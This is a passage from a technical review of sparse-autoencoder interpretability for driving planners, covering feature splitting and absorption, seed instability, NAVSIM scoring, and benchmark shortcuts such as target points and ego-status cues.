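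A second test is more convincing because it varies the path. The first circuit used only the best-scoring paths, which avoid the car ahead. When the researchers repeated the analysis with forward paths likely to hit it, the same features had a much stronger influence on the two heads that predict collisions and time to collision, though they describe the increase only in words. We would expect this increase if the features represent the car ahead as an obstacle. There is no obvious reason why a feature for, say, the grey road surface behind a car would matter more for colliding paths.

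The link that worried the researchers runs from feature 58 to the traffic-light head. They connect this feature with a vehicle close in front, and explain its influence by a correlation in the data. When the ego vehicle comes up close behind another car, an intersection or traffic light is often nearby, so the head could learn to use the car as evidence about the light.

The training data may encourage this. In *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found traffic lights or signs in 65.1% of the scenes in NAVSIM's main test set, but the dataset doesn't label them as objects in the image. They argue that vehicles and road geometry dominate planners' internal features at the expense of small objects like lights. Several kinds of planner drove better when they were also trained to locate lights and signs. Without that training,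 a planner has to find the lights on its own, and they are much smaller in the image than cars.

Still, feature 58 may not be a shortcut. If close vehicles and traffic lights often appear together in the data, the feature might respond partly to the light, and "close vehicle ahead" would be an incomplete name. The influence could also be legitimate, because when a lorry hides the light, the lorry's stopping is evidence of a red light. Edited images like those of Gagvani and colleagues could help here. If removing the car but keeping a red light in the image changed the predicted traffic-light score, the head would be relying on the car even when the light was visible.

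The benchmark is unlikely to reveal any harm from such a shortcut, because a planner that merely followed the car ahead could score almost perfectly on obeying traffic lights. GTRS with the SAE inserted obeyed them in 99.9% of cases by NAVSIM's measure. Li and colleagues report that a planner with less than half the overall score of their best model still reached 99.5% on real scenes and 98.0% on synthetic ones.

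Heads like this one are also hard to interpret because a high score reflects the absence of a violation. The traffic-light head gives its highest score when a path breaks no rule, even if the scene has no traffic light. Most methods for finding what drives an output look for inputs that raise it, but here the informative scenes are those with the lowest scores. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest training future planners to score violations and inverting the result afterwards. This might produce clearer relevance maps, but it wouldn't alter circuits built from absolute changes, since a score and its inverse change by the same amount.

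### How many features to allow

The number of car-ahead features could depend on the size of the SAE's dictionary. Motzkus and Bernhard trained twelve SAEs on GTRS with different sizes and designs, but they didn't count the car-ahead features in each. Instead they measured how well the features matched the ego vehicle's own state, which the planner receives as input: velocity, acceleration and the route command. For each of these $n$ variables $e_j$, they found the single feature most strongly correlated with it, then averaged the results:

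$$\text{match} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_i \big|\mathrm{corr}(z_i, e_j)\big|,$$

where $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$. A value of 1 would mean that every variable had one feature that tracked it perfectly. The table also gives a probe score, based on linear probes that could use all the features together to predict the same variables. The driving score is NAVSIM's overall grade for the chosen paths, from 0 to 1, with the SAE's reconstruction replacing the original activation. Without any SAE, GTRS scored 0.524.

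| SAE | Features | Active at once | Variance explained | Best single match | Probe score | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 64 | 16 | 0.965 | 0.710 | 0.823 | 0.485 |
| TopK | 128 | 32 | 0.981 | 0.757 | 0.845 | 0.418 |
| TopK | 256 | 64 | 0.995 | 0.845 | 0.910 | 0.497 |
| TopK | 1,024 | 64 | 0.990 | 0.801 | 0.893 | 0.510 |
| TopK | 1,024 | 128 | 0.992 | 0.760 | 0.903 | 0.552 |
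| Matryoshka | 64 | 16 | 0.013 | 0.475 | 0.760 | 0.080 |
| Matryoshka | 128 | 32 | 0.981 | 0.560 | 0.841 | 0.441 |
| Matryoshka | 256 | 64 | 0.990 | 0.615 | 0.882 | 0.494 |
| Matryoshka | 1,024 | 64 | 0.990 | 0.721 | 0.898 | 0.508 |
| Matryoshka | 1,024 | 128 | 0.996 | 0.785 | 0.911 | 0.524 |
| Archetypal | 1,024 | 128 | 0.873 | 0.532 | 0.444 | 0.151 |
| Matryoshka and archetypal | 1,024 | 128 | 0.905 | 0.536 | 0.640 | 0.238 |

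For the ordinary TopK SAE, the best single match peaked at 0.845 with 256 features and fell to 0.760 with 1,024 features, 128 of them active. The probe score barely changed, so the larger dictionary still contained the information about the ego vehicle, but spread over more features. Smaller dictionaries also had worse matches, probably because each feature had to cover several things at once.

About half of the fall came from enlarging the dictionary while keeping 64 active features (0.845 to 0.801), and the rest came from doubling the number of active features. Meanwhile, the driving score rose from 0.497 to 0.552. Among these SAEs, the dictionary that was best for driving did not have the individual features that were easiest to match to a known quantity.

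This measure has limits as evidence about splitting. A feature that fires only at high speed would have a modest correlation with speed, even if it were a perfectly reliable sign of fast driving. The probe score also measures more than readability, since it includes a penalty if a probe can tell which recording a scene came from. The planner receives the ego vehicle's speed as an input but has to detect a car ahead from the camera image, so the features for these two concepts may split differently as the dictionary grows.

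The best single match showed the opposite trend in the Matryoshka SAEs, rising steadily with dictionary size from 0.475 to 0.785, although the 64-feature version reconstructed almost nothing and its result is best ignored. In this design, the first few features must reconstruct the activation on their own, as must each larger group that includes them, up to the full dictionary. This encourages the early features to stay general and leaves the details to later ones.

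Motzkus and Bernhard preferred the TopK design because its features matched the ego state better. That holds for the smaller SAEs, but in the largest ones Matryoshka scored 0.785 against TopK's 0.760. So whether a larger dictionary spreads a quantity over more features depends partly on how the SAE is trained.

The two archetypal SAEs did worse on every measure in the table than the TopK and Matryoshka SAEs of the same size. In an archetypal SAE, each feature's direction must be a weighted average of activations from the data, which makes it resemble a typical scene. Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that this encourages memorisation, because NAVSIM contains many similar scenes from the same drives.

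For their other experiments they evidently used the TopK SAE with 256 features, since its driving score matches the one they report later. They mention 256 as a suitable size for the planner's activation, so the dictionary was probably no larger than the activation. A quarter of its features were active for each path, which isn't very sparse. Even this small dictionary contained several features for the car ahead, so a concept can be split without a huge dictionary. The next section covers studies of other networks that examine how much of this splitting comes from the method.

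### Removing three features

In their final experiment, Motzkus and Bernhard set features 177, 59 and 71 to zero in every scene and let GTRS choose its paths again.

| Measure | With SAE | Three features removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 | +0.096 |
| Stays on drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 | +0.130 |
| Correct driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 | +0.070 |
| Time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 | +0.066 |
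| No at-fault collision | 0.918 | 0.972 | +0.054 |
| Obeys traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 | −0.100 |

The result was also 0.069 higher than the unmodified planner's 0.524, a large improvement for a change that needs no retraining. In the examples shown, GTRS replaced fast, risky paths with shorter ones that stayed in the lane.

The way NAVSIM calculates the driving score favours this kind of exchange. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, define it, leaving aside an adjustment for violations that the human driver also committed, as

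$$\text{score} = \prod_{m\in\text{penalties}} s_m \;\times\; \frac{\sum_{m\in\text{quality}} w_m s_m}{\sum_{m\in\text{quality}} w_m}.$$

The penalties cover collisions, the drivable area, driving direction and traffic lights. If a path leaves the drivable area, its penalty term is zero, which makes its whole score zero. Progress is one of five terms in the weighted average, so losing 0.10 of progress lowers that average by about 0.03. Assuming the terms are independent, the improvement on the drivable area alone would raise the driving score from 0.496 to roughly 0.58. Most of the gain could therefore come from choosing shorter paths, which are less likely to leave the road.

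A simpler change, such as giving the predicted progress score less weight or penalising long paths, might have had the same effect. Motzkus and Bernhard didn't try this, and they didn't remove random sets of three features for comparison. That comparison matters because the driving score varied a good deal between SAEs even with no features removed. Inserting the largest TopK SAE raised the score to 0.552, which is 0.028 above the unmodified planner, although the SAE can only approximate the original activations. The 128-feature version lowered it to 0.418 despite reconstructing the activations better than the 64-feature one.

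How the researchers chose the three features is also unclear in some respects. They picked 177 because it had a "negative influence" on several heads, and 59 and 71 because they were correlated with 177 and influenced many heads themselves. The sign of the influence comes from averaging

$$\alpha_{h,i} = \frac{\partial f_h}{\partial z_i}\,(z_i - \bar z_i)$$

over a set of scenes, where $f_h$ is the output of head $h$ and $\bar z_i$ is the feature's average. If a head responded to the feature in strict proportion, the gradient would be constant and this average would be exactly zero, because the deviations from $\bar z_i$ cancel out. As defined, then, a negative sign doesn't simply mean that the feature lowers the score. It would mean that only if $\bar z_i$ came from a wider set of scenes than the ones over which they averaged, such as when they analysed only the scenes with the strongest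 activations.

They don't state which scenes they used to choose the features, and they name the test data only as the NAVSIM evaluation dataset. If they used the same scenes for both, the gain partly reflects how well the chosen features fit those scenes and may be smaller on new ones. A fair test would choose the features on one set of drives and measure the gain on another, keeping all scenes from a drive in the same set because they are so similar.

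The scores are also hard to compare with published ones because the test set is not named. NAVSIM has a main test set of 12,146 scenarios and a harder one of 450, and *SV-WAM* (2026) reports that all planners score markedly lower on the harder one. *DriveFuture* (2026) also distinguishes between two versions of the scoring code, because a later correction changed how the code treats violations that the human driver also committed.

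Before the ablation, Motzkus and Bernhard's planner seems to have been unusually weak at staying on the drivable area. In Li and colleagues' results for the hard test set, every single GTRS model stayed on it in at least 95% of real scenes and about 89% of synthetic ones. Motzkus and Bernhard's planner scored 75% with the SAE inserted, and removing the three features raised this to 88%. The ablation may have repaired a weakness that other versions of GTRS don't have, or one that the SAE partly caused. Motzkus and Bernhard don't report the unmodified planner's drivable-area score, which would help to decide between these explanations.

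Motzkus and Bernhard describe the result as better closed-loop behaviour, but the planner can't react as it drives in NAVSIM, because the simulation follows each four-second path to the end without giving it new input. Cao and colleagues compared a reduced version of the score with true closed-loop simulation for 83 planners and found good agreement ($R^2 = 0.8$). The score is therefore a reasonable guide to which planners drive better in general. This agreement doesn't show that a planner made more cautious by an ablation would drive better, since driving too slowly can cause problems on a longer trip that don't appear in a four-second test.

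The researchers chose the three features for their influence on the scores and don't link any of them to something visible in the scene. The experiment shows that changing a few SAE features can alter how GTRS drives, but this could happen even if no feature matched anything people recognise. The three features might describe the candidate path itself, for example how far or how fast it goes, since removing them shortened the chosen paths and every path has its own activation. Comparing their activations with the length of each path in the vocabulary would be an easy way to check.

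## Whether splitting belongs to the network or to the method

GTRS may have several car-ahead features because the planner itself distinguishes near cars from distant ones and lorries from small cars. Or the planner may have a single representation of the car ahead, which the sparse autoencoder (SAE) split into several features. If the planner makes these distinctions, the separate features are a finding about how it drives; otherwise, they mainly reflect how the SAE was trained. Almost all the research on this question concerns language models.

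Feature splitting occurs when several narrower features in a larger dictionary replace one broad feature in a smaller one. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) expresses this with sets. If the broad feature covers the inputs in $\theta$ and the narrower ones cover $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_r$, then

$$\theta \approx \bigcup_{j=1}^{r}\theta_j, \qquad \theta_j \cap \theta_l \approx \emptyset \ \text{ for } j \neq l.$$

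In feature absorption, a general feature remains but stops firing on some cases because a narrower feature fires on them instead. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a feature for female names that fires on "Mary" and "Jane" but not on "Lily", because another feature is specific to "Lily".

### An invented example

In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 frames show a vehicle ahead, and an SAE has three features for them: near cars (80 frames), distant cars (70) and lorries (50). No two features fire on the same frame, and none fires when the road ahead is clear. Precision is the share of a feature's firings that are on vehicle frames, and recall is the share of the 200 vehicle frames on which the feature fires.

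| Feature | Frames | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near cars | 80 | 100% | 40% | 57 |
| Distant cars | 70 | 100% | 35% | 52 |
| Lorries | 50 | 100% | 25% | 40 |
| Sum of all three | 200 | 100% | 100% | 100 |

A linear probe on the SAE's features would score perfectly, because it can add the three activations and output "yes" whenever the sum is above zero. Its score therefore doesn't show that there are three features.

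Now suppose the researcher finds the near-car feature first, sees a car in all of its strongest examples, and names it "car ahead". Setting this feature to zero affects only 80 of the 200 frames, so the ablation can change the plan in at most 40% of them, even if the planner relies on the concept in all 200. The researcher might wrongly conclude that the planner hardly uses the concept.

To see how absorption arises, suppose instead that the network has one direction for "vehicle ahead" and a perpendicular one for "lorry", and adds the two when a lorry is ahead. An SAE could learn one feature for each direction. Both would fire on the 50 lorry frames, giving 250 firings in total. Alternatively, the lorry feature could represent the sum of the two directions, and the vehicle feature would not fire on lorries. The reconstruction would be equally good with only 200 firings.

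Training favours the second arrangement. If both directions have strength 1, an SAE that penalises total strength has a penalty of $\sqrt{2}$ instead of 2 for each lorry frame, so its total penalty falls from 250 to about 221. In a TopK SAE, the second arrangement frees a slot for another feature.

The vehicle feature would then have 100% precision and 75% recall. All of its misses would be lorries, but an auditor who looked only at scenes where the feature fired wouldn't notice them, because every one of those scenes would show a vehicle.

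Similar arithmetic can produce the three features in the table. Suppose the network has a general vehicle direction plus one each for "near car", "distant car" and "lorry". A faithful SAE would need two active features in each of the 200 frames, whereas the split version would need only one. Finding three features therefore doesn't show that the network lacks a general vehicle direction.

### Absorption in a language model

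Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, first produced the effect in artificial data whose true features they knew. They built activations from four perpendicular features, one firing on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each, and trained an SAE with four units on 100 million of these activations. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. The researchers then made one rare feature fire only when the common one did. The unit for the common feature stopped firing whenever the rare one was present, and the rare feature's unit combined both features' directions.

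They then looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They chose a word's first letter as the concept because its label is never in doubt. Unit 6510 in one SAE looked like a feature for "starts with S" and had an F1 score of 81, but it didn't fire on the word "short". Unit 1085, which responds to "short" in its various forms, fired instead.

Unit 1085's direction aligned only slightly with a probe for initial S (a cosine of 0.12, about a fifth of the main unit's). However, it fired about five times as strongly as the main unit, so it contributed a similar amount of information about the letter. Ablating it impaired the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than ablating any other unit did. This effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues removed the part of its direction along the probe before ablating the unit. The information about S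 had therefore moved into the unit for "short".

"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every sparse autoencoder (SAE) tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. The reported rates are probably too low, because they include only cases in which a single unit took over and the main units did not activate at all.

To identify ordinary splitting, they trained probes that could use only the best unit, the best two, or more. For the letter L, adding a second unit clearly improved the F1 score, because one unit covered lower-case "l" and the other upper-case "L". In the invented example, the score would rise from 57 to 86 to 100 with one, two and three features. Researchers could run the same test on GTRS if they had labels for the car ahead.

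### Larger dictionaries

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an early example of splitting in features for base64, a code that writes binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. An SAE with 512 features had one feature for base64 text. An SAE with 4,096 features had three, one that fired on letters, one on digits and one on passages that encoded ordinary text.

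Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain a network's "true" features, and that smaller ones would summarise them. Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into simpler ones). They tested completeness by moving features between SAEs for the language model GPT-2 Small. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE half its size. Adding features like these to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction, so they carried information it lacked. One such feature fired on the phrase "make sure". Larger dictionaries therefore add new features as well as splitting old ones.

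"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether features are atomic by training a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of a large one. The second SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. A language model given descriptions of a feature's parts picked the matching feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the large SAE's features may contain a good deal that the parts don't capture.

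Leask and colleagues use coloured shapes to explain why such composites form. With three colours and three shapes, six features can describe every combination, but two must be active for each one. With nine features, one for each combination (such as "blue square"), only one must be active at a time, so the sparsity objective favours these when the dictionary is large enough.

If the planner represents "vehicle ahead" and "white" separately, an SAE can still learn a "white vehicle ahead" feature, because it can then use one active feature instead of two. It can do this even if the planner never uses the combination. This could explain why some car-ahead features in GTRS seemed sensitive to colour.

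### Different random seeds

The random seed sets an SAE's initial weights. If splitting followed divisions in the network, two SAEs trained on the same activations from different seeds should divide concepts the same way.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the language model Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. They paired the features across the two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. Only 42% of features were shared, and only 30% for SAEs with 131,000 features on the larger model Llama 3 8B. When they trained SAEs on Pythia with nine different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the others. Some of these were easy to interpret, including one that fired on abbreviated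 country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

The overlap shrank as the dictionary grew and as more features were active at once. It was greater for SAEs that penalise total activation strength than for TopK SAEs, which both the GTRS and SMTS studies used.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tested which features recur across 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features and trained on the same layer of GPT-2. They compared only the decoder directions, which is a looser test. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%.

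The researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features fired less often. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing the stable ones. In an SAE that penalised total strength, 81% of features were stable and only 0.3% unstable, but it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK.

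Unstable features weren't simply noise, however, because as a group they occupied nearly the same region of activation space in SAEs trained from different seeds. That region had fewer dimensions than the one occupied by the stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in almost every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Each SAE had recovered the plane, but with different axes within it.

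In a control experiment, SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, produced hardly any stable features. Yet automatically generated descriptions of some features still predicted well when those features fired. A convincing description is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the network has learned. The feature names in GTRS rest largely on similar descriptions, although people wrote those.

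### Missed cases and chance matches

The examples that activate a feature most strongly don't show which similar inputs it misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, used a language model to write new texts similar to those examples, then counted how many made the feature fire. Of the features they tested from an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about a million features, 1,347 were highly interpretable by an automatic score. Of these, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts, including 23 that fired on no more than a fifth.

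The new texts were good imitations. In a blind test, people judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% for real examples themselves. In all seven types of SAE tested, average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. The method leaves out rare features, which are especially relevant to driving.

A driving version would generate new scenes that resemble a feature's strongest examples. The near-car feature in the invented example would pass because the new scenes would also show near cars. High sensitivity therefore doesn't rule out splitting. Even a general vehicle feature that misses lorries might pass, since none of the scenes shown to the generator would contain a lorry.

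A separate problem is that some features in a dictionary of thousands will correlate with any given label by chance. Enkhbayar (2025) addressed this in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* with knockoffs, artificial copies that keep the correlations among features but have no link to the label beyond what the originals provide. A feature counts as a discovery only if it predicts the label clearly better than its copy. With film-review sentiment as the label and a target of at most 10% false discoveries, 129 of the 512 most active features in an SAE for the language model Pythia-70M passed this test.

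Enkhbayar goes too far in concluding that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. Many of them may accurately represent something other than sentiment. Splitting can also hide real features from this test, because a feature adds little to the prediction when its near-duplicates are already included. The 10% guarantee is also doubtful, since the method assumed bell-shaped activations, whereas SAE activations are never negative and often exactly zero.

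There is less evidence from vision networks. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on two image networks, CLIP and DINOv2. They found a CLIP feature that fired on the Brazilian flag, views of Rio de Janeiro and the pavement pattern of Copacabana Beach, but not on the Argentinian flag or Machu Picchu. The nearest DINOv2 feature also fired on Brazilian pictures, but in a large photo collection it fired most strongly on lamps. They also report that suppressing features for "sand" or "grass" left the network's labels for the rest of the scene intact. The study suggests that SAEs can find usable features in image networks, but it doesn't measure how often those features split or miss cases.

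### Structure in the network or an effect of training

The artificial examples provide the best evidence that the method is responsible. Chanin and colleagues knew which features existed, and the SAE still distorted them. *C2R* (2026) traces both splitting and absorption to objectives that reward sparsity on each input separately. Such objectives don't encourage the SAE to use the same feature for the same concept in different inputs.

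The seed experiments suggest that splitting belongs to the network, at least for the features that recur in nearly every run and are missing from a random model. But agreement between seeds shows only that the SAEs reached the same solution. In the artificial hierarchy that Chanin and colleagues studied, absorption lowers the training loss, so SAEs trained from many seeds could all learn the same gap.

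Some concepts also have no natural number of pieces. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B arranges ages, temperatures, colours and days of the week along smooth curves or surfaces. Moving an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changed the model's answers just as gradually, so the model seems to use this arrangement. An SAE can describe a curve with a few features that are all active along its whole length, or it can "tile" the curve with features that each cover one stretch.

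The distance to the car ahead is continuous. If a planner represents it along a curve, the features for near and distant cars are tiles, each covering a section of that curve. The difference between near and far is then real and probably useful to the planner, but the SAE determines the number of tiles and the boundaries between them. An SAE trained with a different seed might have a boundary at 15 metres instead of 25. Bhalla and colleagues give this tiling as one reason why SAEs from different seeds disagree.

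For lorries and cars, researchers could test the planner's activations without an SAE by training a probe to distinguish near cars from an empty road, then trying it on distant cars and lorries. If it still worked, the network would probably have a shared "vehicle ahead" direction that the SAE had divided. They would need to match the scenes for speed and road type, since the probe could otherwise succeed by detecting slow traffic.

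### Remedies

Nested dictionaries, the Matryoshka design that Motzkus and Bernhard tried on GTRS, may prevent absorption because the early features must reconstruct the input without the later ones. In the invented example, the early group might contain the vehicle feature but not the lorry feature. If the vehicle feature did not fire on lorries, the early group would reconstruct those 50 frames badly, so training discourages this failure. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that a standard SAE showed absorption in an artificial hierarchy and a nested one avoided it.

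*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that nested SAEs substantially reduced absorption and splitting on Gemma 2 2B while reconstructing activations competitively. However, nested SAEs aren't guaranteed to learn the same features in another training run. *C2R* instead adds a training term that favors consistent feature selection across inputs, and reports less splitting and absorption without worse reconstruction.

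Other remedies address the disagreement between seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the features that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. They also mention archetypal SAEs, which other researchers developed to make features in vision models more stable but which did poorly on GTRS.

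Researchers can also leave the SAE as it is and treat several features as one unit. Ablating all three vehicle features together would remove the concept from all 200 frames. It is hard to decide which features belong together, because tiles of the same concept rarely fire at the same time. In the invented example, the near-car and distant-car features have a correlation of −0.08. Clustering by positive correlation, as Gagvani and colleagues did on SMTS, could not join these two directly.

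Bhalla and colleagues therefore look for groups of features with a statistical model that accounts for which features tend to fire together and which tend not to. On artificial data with known curves, this method recovered the right groups and their shapes. On a language model, it found curves they had already identified using labels and also new ones. They still consider the approach unreliable because many features respond to several concepts at once.

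A multi-dimensional feature would make regrouping unnecessary. It would represent a concept as a plane or a larger subspace, and the position inside it would give, for example, the distance to the car. In tests on artificial data, an ordinary SAE came closest to this when about four features were active at a time. With fewer, it split the curves among unrelated groups of features, and with more, it spread each curve over many redundant ones. The best number would depend on how many concepts a typical scene contains, which nobody knows for a driving planner.

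### From language models to driving

The argument for absorption should apply to any network whose activations add a general direction to a more specific one, provided the SAE's training rewards sparsity. Road scenes contain many suitable hierarchies, such as lorries within vehicles and red arrows within red lights. Experiments would have to show whether a planner stores both levels as separate directions. A planner that responds to every vehicle in the same way may have no lorry direction, in which case no lorry feature could absorb the vehicle feature.

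The rates are less likely to carry over to driving networks. The main SAEs for SMTS and GTRS had a few hundred features, compared with between 768 and about a million in the language-model SAEs. In dictionaries this small, merging several concepts into one feature may be a bigger problem than splitting one concept across several. A quarter of the GTRS features were active at once, compared with 0.4% in the main experiment of Gerasimov and colleagues. Absorption becomes rarer as more features are active, but agreement between seeds gets worse.

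Driving data also makes agreement between seeds harder to interpret. Because driving datasets are repetitive, two SAEs trained on the same drives could both learn a feature for one particular vehicle. Researchers would need to train the SAEs on separate sets of drives and check which features both SAEs learn.

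## Cues and categories that drivers have no word for

A planner's features may also match no scene concept at all, even if the SAE represents the network well. This can happen in three different ways:

- The feature tracks a mixture that people can describe but have no common name for, such as a wet road at night.
- It tracks a cue from the recording or the route, such as the map coordinates of the next navigation point. People understand the cue once someone explains it, but no driver would steer by it.
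- It tracks a pattern in the image that people can't readily perceive.

A feature that responds to a mixture of things may be sensible, and an engineer only needs a longer description of it. A planner that relies on a cue from the recording can fail on a new road. Imperceptible patterns are the hardest to audit because people can't find them by looking at the scenes. Most of the evidence from driving is about cues, because researchers can remove an input and see what changes.

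### Slowing down for something that may happen

The "slow left turn" cluster in SMTS is a mixture of this sort. Another may explain the target speeds of TransFuser, a network that drives in the CARLA simulator using a camera and a laser scanner. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) trained it on an autopilot that chose among four target speeds (29, 18, 7 and 0 km/h), but TransFuser's own target speeds covered the whole range. For example, it slowed down at a green light. The researchers suggest that it averaged two possible futures because the light might turn red.

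The network assigned a probability to each of the four speeds. When it drove at the most likely speed, it hit other vehicles 1.25 times per kilometre. Driving at the probability-weighted average reduced this to 0.83, compared with 0.70 for the version that predicted positions directly.

A feature behind this behaviour might respond to green lights, junctions and cyclists near the lane, since the car may have to stop for any of them. Jaeger and colleagues didn't look for such a feature in the activations. A driving instructor might call this mixture "covering the brake", though other people may have no name for it.

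### Steering towards points on a map

Like other CARLA planners of its time, TransFuser received its route as target points, which are map coordinates in the centre of the lane, about 30 metres apart on average. Jaeger and colleagues trained one version with these points and another with plain commands such as "turn right at the next junction". In towns new to both, the version with target points completed 84% of its routes on average and never strayed far from them. The version with commands completed 56% on average and strayed far from its route 0.86 times per kilometre.

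To find out why, the researchers forced the car out of its lane. The planned path then bent towards the nearest target point. The autopilot had always driven through these points, so aiming at one brings a straying car back to the lane centre. But if the next point lies beyond a bend, the car cuts the corner and enters the oncoming lane.

In one such scene, TransFuser also produced a fairly accurate overhead map of the road, which it had been trained to do as an extra task. Its activations therefore contained the shape of the road, but its planned path didn't follow the road. A probe for lane markings could have scored well in this scene even though the car was about to drive into oncoming traffic.

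Jaeger and colleagues suspected that averaging scene information over space hurt driving. Replacing that step with an attention mechanism that preserves positions raised route completion to 93% and roughly halved collisions with static objects.

The bias persisted in later versions. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, found that TransFuser's successor steered aggressively towards a target point in the neighbouring lane regardless of traffic, and did the same when the point lay inside an obstacle. They attributed this to the fact that a single point gives little information about a manoeuvre with several steps, and that the point entered the network through a small component after most of the scene processing.

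Removing this component and supplying the target point alongside the scene information raised the driving score on two CARLA benchmarks, from 34 to 41 on Longest6 v2 and from 85 to 87 on Bench2Drive. Giving the network three successive target points instead of one raised the scores by another one or two points. The car also strayed from its route more often, because it no longer snapped back towards the target points. This is good evidence that the older version had used them to correct its steering. After training on a larger dataset, the new version scored 95 on Bench2Drive, 8 points above the previous best, so it didn't need the old shortcut to score well there.

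### Planning from the car's own motion

On nuScenes, a dataset of recorded drives in Boston and Singapore, a planner can do well without any view of the road. Zhai, Feng and colleagues trained a small network on 21 numbers describing the car's past positions, speed, acceleration and route command (*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, 2023). Its predicted path was 0.29 metres from the recorded one on average, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, a camera-based planner. Its collision rate was slightly higher (0.19% against 0.14%), a difference of only two or three test samples.

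The dataset makes this easy. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, counted 73.9% of it as straight driving, in which carrying on as before is usually right. The route command also revealed part of the answer, because it was "left" if the recorded car moved more than 2 metres to the left over the next three seconds, the period the network had to predict.

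Zhai and colleagues' result shows what scores well on the benchmark, but VAD might still have used its cameras. Li, Yu and colleagues tested whether it did by altering its inputs. The detection score measures how well VAD located objects.

| Input to VAD | Average path error | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.37 m | 45.5 |
| Blank camera images | 0.46 m | 0.0 |
| Speed halved | 3.19 m | 45.5 |
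| Speed set to zero | 6.16 m | 45.5 |

Any planner that uses speed would misjudge distances if it received the wrong speed, so the large errors with a false speed aren't a fault in themselves. The small error with blank images is more revealing, but it slightly understates the role of the cameras, since blank images also raised the collision rate from 0.33% to 0.54% and the rate of hitting the road edge from 2.5% to 3.7%.

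*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) points out that tests like these don't show whether visual evidence is missing from the activations or present but unconnected to the action. VAD's detection score gives a partial answer for that network, which located objects when its cameras worked even though its path barely depended on the images.

The answer may differ for a simpler planner that Li, Yu and colleagues trained only to predict the car's path. Its activations were strongest in the area ahead of the car, but in a version that also took the car's speed and acceleration as inputs, they were strongest close to the car and often behind it. The researchers concluded that this second version had learned almost nothing useful from the images. Like the PilotNet masks, these results show where activations were strong but not what they represented.

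### What newer benchmarks changed

The designers of NAVSIM removed scenes that a planner could solve by holding a constant speed. On NAVSIM's first version, a simple network given only the car's own motion and route command scores 66 out of 100, while the best camera-based planners score about 94. Removing those scenes eliminates much of the nuScenes shortcut, but *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) identifies another shortcut.

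The researchers replaced the camera input of DrivoR, a trajectory-scoring planner, with memories of earlier drives, then fine-tuned the planner on these memories. Each memory held the vectors that DrivoR's image encoder had computed at a place within 20 metres of the car's current position. A memory can include a pedestrian crossing, but not who is on it now or whether the light is red. Every version in the table also received the car's current speed and route command.

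| Information about the scene | NAVSIM v1 | NAVSIM v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 93.7 | 46.7 | 61.0 |
| Memories of earlier drives | 91.1 | 45.0 | 34.7 |
| Detailed map | 86.6 | 40.8 | – |
| None | 72.9 | 28.3 | 11.6 |

On NAVSIM, the planner did almost as well with memories in place of cameras. The recorded car is often already braking when the test begins, and each planned path covers only four seconds. The memory-based planner also drove more cautiously, especially where traffic is often dense, so it made somewhat less progress but avoided collisions. Removing features 177, 59 and 71 from GTRS produced a similar trade-off.

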